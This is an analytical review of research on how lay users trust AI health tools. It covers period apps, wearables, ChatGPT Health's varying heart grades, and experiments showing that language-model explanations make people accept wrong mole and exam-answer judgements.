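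The study can't show how common these effects are, because the interviewees were volunteers, partly from the first researcher's own network, and several had studied or worked with AI. The researchers had heard about self-fulfilling predictions in the interviews before they started their journals, so they may have been looking for them. The problem also isn't specific to AI, since one woman who tracked her cycle with pen and paper stopped because doing so seemed to influence how she felt. Some of the predictions may also have been accurate. Premenstrual symptoms are real, and the researcher with the headaches had very regular cycles and seven years of data in her app.

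Even a description of the data can imply a judgement. Another of the researchers has polycystic ovary syndrome, which makes her periods irregular. Her apps kept labelling her period "late", even in the mode meant for irregular cycles, and she felt that this treated her body as faulty. She preferred it when one app showed only that it was cycle day 92, which she could interpret for herself.

### "It matches how I feel"

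Users of health wearables also judge them by comparing the readings with how they feel. For *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China, aged 61 to 76, who had used health monitors for at least four months. In a typical response, one participant said they paid little attention to a report of a bad night if they felt fine, but concluded that the device was right if they felt very tired. Another trusted a high reading after exercise because they could feel their heart beating fast, but thought similar readings at other times were exaggerated.

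Checking a reading against how one feels is sensible, and it at least gives people a reason to doubt a device. But it works badly for things a person can't feel, such as much of the disrupted sleep recorded in the caffeine trial. Meng and colleagues warn that matching a reading to bodily sensation "can reinforce error as easily as correct it". If a user reads her sleep score before deciding how tired she is, the score may also influence her answer, as the period predictions seem to have done.

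The participants' other clues were weaker still. One chose a monitor for over 300 yuan rather than a similar one for over 70, because they thought anything so cheap must be a toy. Another distrusted a device that displayed only a heart rate and preferred one with curves and charts, though they couldn't explain what the charts meant. To a third, the label "AI sleep analysis" made a product seem more advanced. Meng and colleagues call the difference between what users can see and what they need to know an *observability gap*. They suggest showing how long the user wore the device, how good the sensor contact was and when an estimate is unreliable. They did not test the participants' devices, so they can't say how often this trust was misplaced.

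### Asking the same question again

A user without medical knowledge can check an app by asking it the same question twice. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, describes a test of this kind in *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He used ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had announced that month in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). He gave it ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade his heart health.

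The chatbot gave him an F. When he objected, it described the grade as a rough judgement based only on device data and suggested connecting his medical records. He did, and the grade rose to a D. His doctor told him his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the chatbot's analysis "baseless".

As Fowler repeated the question, ChatGPT's grade moved between F and B. ChatGPT also failed to retain his age, his gender and some recent measurements, and sometimes left out blood tests it had access to. Grades from Anthropic's Claude varied less, from C to B−. Fowler doesn't say how many times he asked or list the reasons given each time, so his test shows that the grades and the information used both varied, but not how often. His heart can't have changed much between questions, so most of those grades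 must have been wrong.

The stated reasons also had problems. Much of ChatGPT's negative assessment cited his VO2 max, the most oxygen his body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, but the watch only estimates it, and independent researchers have found that its estimates can be 13% too low on average. His resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the devices measured it differently, but ChatGPT treated the figures as a clear sign about his health. GPT-5-nano made the same mistake with the 25-hour sleep. Fowler also couldn't be sure that the VO2 max had lowered his grade unless he removed it and asked again many times.

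OpenAI said it could not reproduce such wide swings, and that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently in each conversation. Anthropic said chatbots' answers naturally vary. Fowler's results may not hold for the current product, because he tested an early version with a waiting list and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a wider release to US users that July.

A later comparison suggests that problems with the data may be less severe but still matter. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026), physicians and medical students rated sleep advice for 30 people while looking at each person's wearable record. For describing the data accurately, the two physicians gave "GPT Health" an average of 3.80 and the researchers' own much smaller model 4.80. For basing interpretations and advice on the data, they gave the two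 systems 4.10 and 4.80. The researchers were testing their own product against a rival, and ratings of one answer per person can't show whether a second answer would have agreed with the first.

The evidence on wearable makers' own AI coaches is thinner. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experimental Fitbit feature that worked out which data and calculations a user's question needed before answering. That should reduce invented figures, though a model could still invent a cause. TechRadar's *Nonstop lies from the AI* reports Fitbit users' anger at made-up information in the redesigned Google Health app. In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, Boxall (2026) concluded after several weeks of use that Google's newer health features could sometimes do more harm than good, and criticised the lack of clarity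 about how well they work. Complaints and one reviewer's experience can't establish how often the coaches are wrong or whether they contradict themselves.

OpenAI told Fowler that it was working to make ChatGPT Health's responses more stable. More stable grades would spare users some needless alarm, but would not make the grades correct. Claude's grades varied less, but Fowler found that Claude also relied too uncritically on the watch's estimate of his VO2 max. If ChatGPT had given him an F every time, he would have lost the clearest sign that something was wrong.

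## Skin-cancer and symptom checkers: how lay users act on explanations

Fowler had a doctor who could tell him that ChatGPT's F was wrong. Many people consult a health app because they can't reach a doctor, or to find out whether they need one, so the harm from a wrong answer depends on what they decide next. A few experiments have measured these decisions directly, and the most informative used photographs of moles.

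### Judging moles with an AI's help

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The participants first read a short lesson on the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours. Each then judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image classifier the researchers had trained. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was always right about ten and wrong about two.

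Some participants saw only the classifier's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the answer, three similar photographs from the classifier's training data, or a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
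|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Across all four versions, the AI raised people's average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Copying the classifier every time would have raised it to 83.3%.

Text explanations produced the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. If 100 users each checked 12 moles with text explanations, they would get 134 more right among the 1,000 that the classifier judged correctly, and 42 more wrong among the other 200. With confidence alone, the figures would be 86 and 29. The net gain would therefore be larger with text (92 compared with 57), although the four versions did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the difference in loss between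 text and confidence alone was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.035).

Counting all mistakes equally is a poor way to judge a cancer checker, because one missed melanoma can matter more than many unnecessary appointments. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11 points on harmless moles but by only half a point on melanomas, which could be chance, so its main benefit was fewer false alarms.

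The benefit also depends on the classifier. If it is right in a share p of cases and users respond as they did in this experiment, text changes their accuracy by

13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p) points

This is zero when p is about 0.61, so text from a classifier that was right less often would leave users worse off than having no AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT computer scientist who co-wrote the study, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong model hurts people's performance more than a right one helps it. She said overall accuracy rose because "we were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

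Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness, but participants were poor at telling good text explanations from bad ones. When the AI was right, poorly rated text still improved people's answers more than poorly rated heat maps or photographs did. Text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong, so those who needed a second opinion had less reason to seek one.

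### What the text described

GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, although Xu and colleagues call the text an explanation of the reason for the model's prediction. GPT-4V received the photograph and the classifier's label, with instructions to explain the diagnosis to a lay person using the ABCDE rule, so it described medical features of the mole that would support the label. The text justifies the answer, like the hypothetical sleep app's sentence about coffee, and any match with the classifier's real reasons would be a coincidence.

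When the classifier's label was wrong, GPT-4V's explanations supported the wrong diagnosis. In one case, the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." It seldom described signs that were entirely absent; more often, the signs were only partly present or hard to see. A lay reader who reads about an irregular border and then looks for one will probably find it.

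The prompt may have made the text more persuasive than it had to be. It told GPT-4V to list only features it was certain of, as briefly as possible, and to add nothing else, which left no room to express doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have produced a confident tone.

The heat maps did come from the classifier, and they misled people hardly more than confidence alone did. The experiment can't show whether their closer link to the model explains this, because heat maps also differ from text in other ways. For example, a heat map is harder for a lay person to interpret than a sentence, so people may have paid less attention to it. Testing the effect of faithfulness would require two texts in the same style, one describing the classifier's real reasons and the other describing only the mole.

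### Doctors, and seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a much harder task, which was to name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, from a wide range of skin diseases. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by 21.5 points with it. Confidence alone helped them most (25.8 points) and text least (17.7 points), though the difference could be due to chance. But doctors who read the text had a better sense of when they were right.

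Wrong AI answers barely changed the doctors' accuracy, which the researchers interpret as resilience. Another reason is that the doctors were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not change the score. Expertise does seem to help, and the better evidence for this is that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more often than the doctors did. But the study can't show how well doctors would resist bad advice on cases they usually get right.

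Some participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, then reconsidered with the AI hidden. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the study, reports that people who saw the AI first became more deferential, but the paper's numbers are less clear. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, for lay people and doctors alike. The share of fully deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher when the AI came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who read text.

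A person counted as "deferential" if they misjudged every photograph that the AI misjudged. Lay people saw only two such photographs, and someone who ignored the AI could also get both wrong. This may partly explain why deferential lay people had been less accurate on their own (65.8%, versus 72.5% for the others). But it also makes sense that people who find the task hardest rely on the AI most, and they are the people a mole checker is meant to help.

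### Faithfulness against prior knowledge

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, came closer to testing the two standards against each other. It varied an explanation's faithfulness separately from its *alignment*, meaning its agreement with what experts know. For a chest X-ray, an aligned explanation highlights the diseased part of the lung, while an unaligned one highlights an irrelevant area.

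The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, and each group served as experts on one task and lay people on another. The doctors, unlike the students, knew how to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on an X-ray. The researchers taught only the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies. As a check, they taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species, and the two groups then responded alike.

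Each task had four images, one for each combination of faithful or unfaithful and aligned or unaligned explanation. The researchers drew the highlights by hand and gave each explanation a faithfulness score near 0 or near 1. They described this score as the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation and the model would give the same answer. Participants then recommended or rejected the model on a scale from −2 to +2. The table gives the average rise in that rating when an explanation was aligned or faithful.

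| Participants and task | Effect of alignment (faithful / unfaithful explanations) | Effect of faithfulness (aligned / unaligned explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay: students, X-rays | 0.23 / 0 | 0.32 / 0.09 |
| Lay: doctors, butterflies | −0.1 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.8 |
| Expert: doctors, X-rays | 1.81 / 1.11 | 0.82 / 0.11 |
| Expert: students, butterflies | 1.5 / 1.05 | 0.5 / 0.05 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on alignment and lay people on faithfulness. The finding about experts is solid, since all four of their alignment effects were statistically significant. Doctors trusted a model more when the heat map highlighted the right part of the lung, even if the score beside it showed that the highlights did not reflect how the model worked. One doctor wrote that the heat map mattered more than any "F value stats."

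The finding about lay people is much weaker. Only one of their four faithfulness effects was significant, and it came from doctors looking at butterflies. On the medical task, nothing significantly affected the students' trust. (The paper prints its threshold for significance as 0.0001, but its own formula gives 0.0014, which fits the results it marks as significant.)

Han and colleagues say that lay people "correctly" focus on faithfulness, but a high faithfulness score is not in itself a reason to trust a model. If a faithful explanation highlights the corner of an X-ray, the model is relying on the wrong part of the image and should be rejected. An expert can see that, but a lay person sees only the high score. Lay people need both a faithful explanation and someone to tell them whether its reasons are good.

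The participants also saw a faithfulness score, which users of real health apps normally don't have. Without it, they could have judged the explanations only by the highlights. The experiment therefore shows at most that some lay people will use such a score, not that they can recognise a faithful explanation. It was also small, used imaginary models and asked people to act as advisers to a company or regulator rather than as patients.

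### Symptom checkers and trust

In a symptom checker, the type of explanation may matter less than designers hope. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (2021), Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues showed 750 healthy people in the UK a three-minute video of a chatbot diagnosing a headache as either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head that needs urgent care. The researchers had looked at ten commercial symptom checkers, which typically gave a one-sentence reason. They compared two common kinds of reason with a counterfactual explanation and with no explanation.

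| Explanation | Reason given for temporal arteritis |
|---|---|
| Main symptoms | Severe pain at the temples and a painful scalp and jaw |
| Other patients | 8,217 people with the same symptoms had this diagnosis |
| Counterfactual | Without the scalp and jaw pain, the answer would have been migraine |
| None | No reason |

Participants answered 12 questions about trust. The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for migraine (p = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (p = 0.09), and leaving the explanation out had no clear effect either. Woodcock and colleagues suggest that the rest of the conversation worked as an explanation, because viewers could follow the chatbot's questions and form their own theory.

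No AI model had made the diagnoses, so none of the explanations could be faithful to one, and participants had no way to notice this. The researchers based the symptoms in the explanations on a medical adviser's knowledge. They chose a large number of earlier patients, 8,217 for both the common disease and the rare one, because interviewees had found the AI less advanced when the numbers were low. The videos also contained no wrong diagnoses, so the experiment could not measure overreliance.

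Viewers were selective about accepting the chatbot's advice. Of those who saw the temporal arteritis diagnosis, 71.2% agreed that the patient should follow the advice, compared with 57.5% of those who saw the migraine diagnosis. Woodcock and colleagues conclude that users of symptom checkers are not subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because a computer gave it. That conclusion is too strong, because lay people often followed wrong answers about moles. People watching a video about someone else's headache may also be more sceptical than a frightened patient.

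The comments after the survey may be more useful to a designer. Of the 195 people who left one, 59 worried that the chatbot had missed something more serious. They wanted to know why the chatbot's answer was not the illness they feared most, and a list of matching symptoms does not explain that. A better explanation for someone afraid of a stroke would list the signs of stroke she does not have and what to do if they appear.

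### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge answers to questions they were unlikely to be able to answer themselves. The questions were science and mathematics problems from India's engineering entrance exam, and the answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The participants were in five groups of 25.

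| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, and the text about moles had the same effect. Arguments on both sides worked best, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only format that improved both, but their figures show that the summary also improved both, by smaller amounts. Each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgements, so a drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

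People were also poor judges of which explanations came from the process that produced the answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They found DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning helpful for this in only 56.5% of cases. The hint tests showed that this reasoning may not be fully faithful either, but it did come from the model that gave the answer.

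### Satisfied users, and what users ask for

Developers often ask users whether they like an explanation. *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 1,252 adults in Canada. Each participant answered 20 questions on topics such as sleep, work and friends, and received a predicted well-being score from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of five explanation formats or to none, and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

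A chart raised satisfaction by 0.92 points, sliders for changing one's answers by 0.91, text by 0.85 and a numerical breakdown by 0.78. The four formats did not differ significantly from one another. Comparing the user with the population added 0.22 points, which narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.055).

The score was wrong by 12.6 points on average when compared with a standard questionnaire that participants completed afterwards. The size of the error had no significant relationship with how satisfied participants were. Someone whose score was off by 25 points liked the explanation about as much as someone whose score was almost exactly right, so a developer could not tell from satisfaction ratings that an app's scores were poor.

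Users were not more satisfied with explanations that told them more about the model, either. The numerical breakdown showed how many points each factor contributed, which described the model exactly because the model was a weighted sum. The chart showed the user's answers on each factor, not their effect on the score, yet people liked it at least as much. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues decided against counterfactual explanations because users might mistake them for advice, but users might make the same mistake with a slider that raises the score as they move "sleep quality".

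Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, asked 137 people in Bangladesh general questions about health apps. Respondents saw AI as useful for preliminary guidance, but they wanted a human to check its advice and worried about not understanding its logic. Graduates trusted it less than current undergraduates did (an average of 3.14 compared with 3.66). The sample was educated and proficient in English, so the survey is weak evidence about people with less schooling, who may depend more on apps where doctors are scarce.

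People want a human to check these tools' advice, yet 43.7% of respondents in Woodcock and colleagues' survey said they would use a symptom checker if they couldn't speak to a clinician. People also want to understand the AI's logic, but an explanation can easily give them a false sense that they do, since people found an argument written by another model more enlightening than the original model's reasoning.

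### Testing instead of explaining

Ghassemi had argued against relying on explanations five years before the mole study appeared. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), she, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam say that current methods can't reassure anyone about an individual decision. A heat map, for example, shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not what about them mattered, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. They recommend testing a system thoroughly, including on patients from other places, and oppose making explanations a condition of use. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors rely on because trials have shown that it is safe and effective, even though scientists still dispute how it works.

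The experiments with lay people mostly support them. Explanations made people follow the AI more, and did little to help them notice its mistakes.

One objection is that testing on hospital patients would have missed the pneumonia project's asthma rule, which researchers found by reading the model. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam can accept this, because they think explanations help developers find faults. They argue mainly against using explanations to justify individual decisions at the bedside, and that argument applies more strongly to lay users.

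Heat maps could help users spot individual errors, which average accuracy from testing can't do, but lay people in the mole study do not seem to have used them this way. If a mole checker is right 83% of the time, a user can't tell from that figure whether her result is among the 17% that are wrong. She might be able to tell from a heat map that highlights a hair or a plaster. This idea is reasonable, because people in the study did outperform the AI on some photographs with unusual or irrelevant features. But when the AI was wrong, lay people with heat maps lost 15.3 points, compared with 14.6 for those without.

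Another reply is that people need the real reasons for interests besides safety, such as challenging an insurer's decision. This supports faithful explanations of such decisions, but not persuasive text in an app for checking one's own skin.

The paracetamol analogy also implies more testing than developers might expect. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, so the equivalent trial of a mole checker would measure whether people with melanoma see a doctor sooner, rather than whether the classifier labels photographs correctly. In the mole study, the classifier was right 83.3% of the time, but the people using it were right only 75.8% of the time. They were labelling photographs of strangers' skin, so even their accuracy doesn't show whether they would decide to make an appointment.

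### Remedies tried on people

Xu and colleagues most firmly recommend asking users to judge first, at least when the users are clinicians. This takes little effort, but the evidence that it protects lay people is weak. The losses in the table of mole results compare people's own first answers with their answers after seeing the AI, so these people had already judged first and still lost 21.1 points with text.

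Showing the AI's confidence does not seem to be enough either. People who saw only the classifier's answer and confidence still lost 14.6 points when it was wrong. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but did not improve their decisions, probably because a score of 80% means that one answer in five is wrong without showing which. A confidence score could still help if the app used it to decide when to withhold an answer and send the user to a doctor.

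Xu and colleagues also suggest showing lay users similar photographs instead of text, because comparing images takes more thought than reading a verdict. Their results give little support to this. When the AI was wrong, similar photographs led to a larger loss than heat maps or confidence alone, possibly because the software chose photographs with the same label as its prediction. Showing the closest melanomas beside the closest harmless moles would be a fairer comparison.

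*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students on chest X-rays. Text explanations led to considerable overreliance, and adding heat maps reduced it. Explanations containing correct medical facts also made participants more likely to agree with the AI when its diagnosis was wrong. Lay people might not benefit from combining text with heat maps, because they know less about where to look on an image.

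Explanations that give arguments for and against an answer seem the most promising for lay users, though the study behind them was small. They supply some of the counterarguments that a doctor would know from training. For a mole that the classifier calls harmless, an app could write: "Its colour is even, which is reassuring. One edge is uneven, which can be a warning sign. This app is wrong about one mole in six, so show a doctor any mole that is changing." The text would still describe the mole rather than the classifier's reasons, and the app would have to say so. The text might also lead more people with harmless moles to see a doctor, which would undo part of the benefit that lay users got from the AI.
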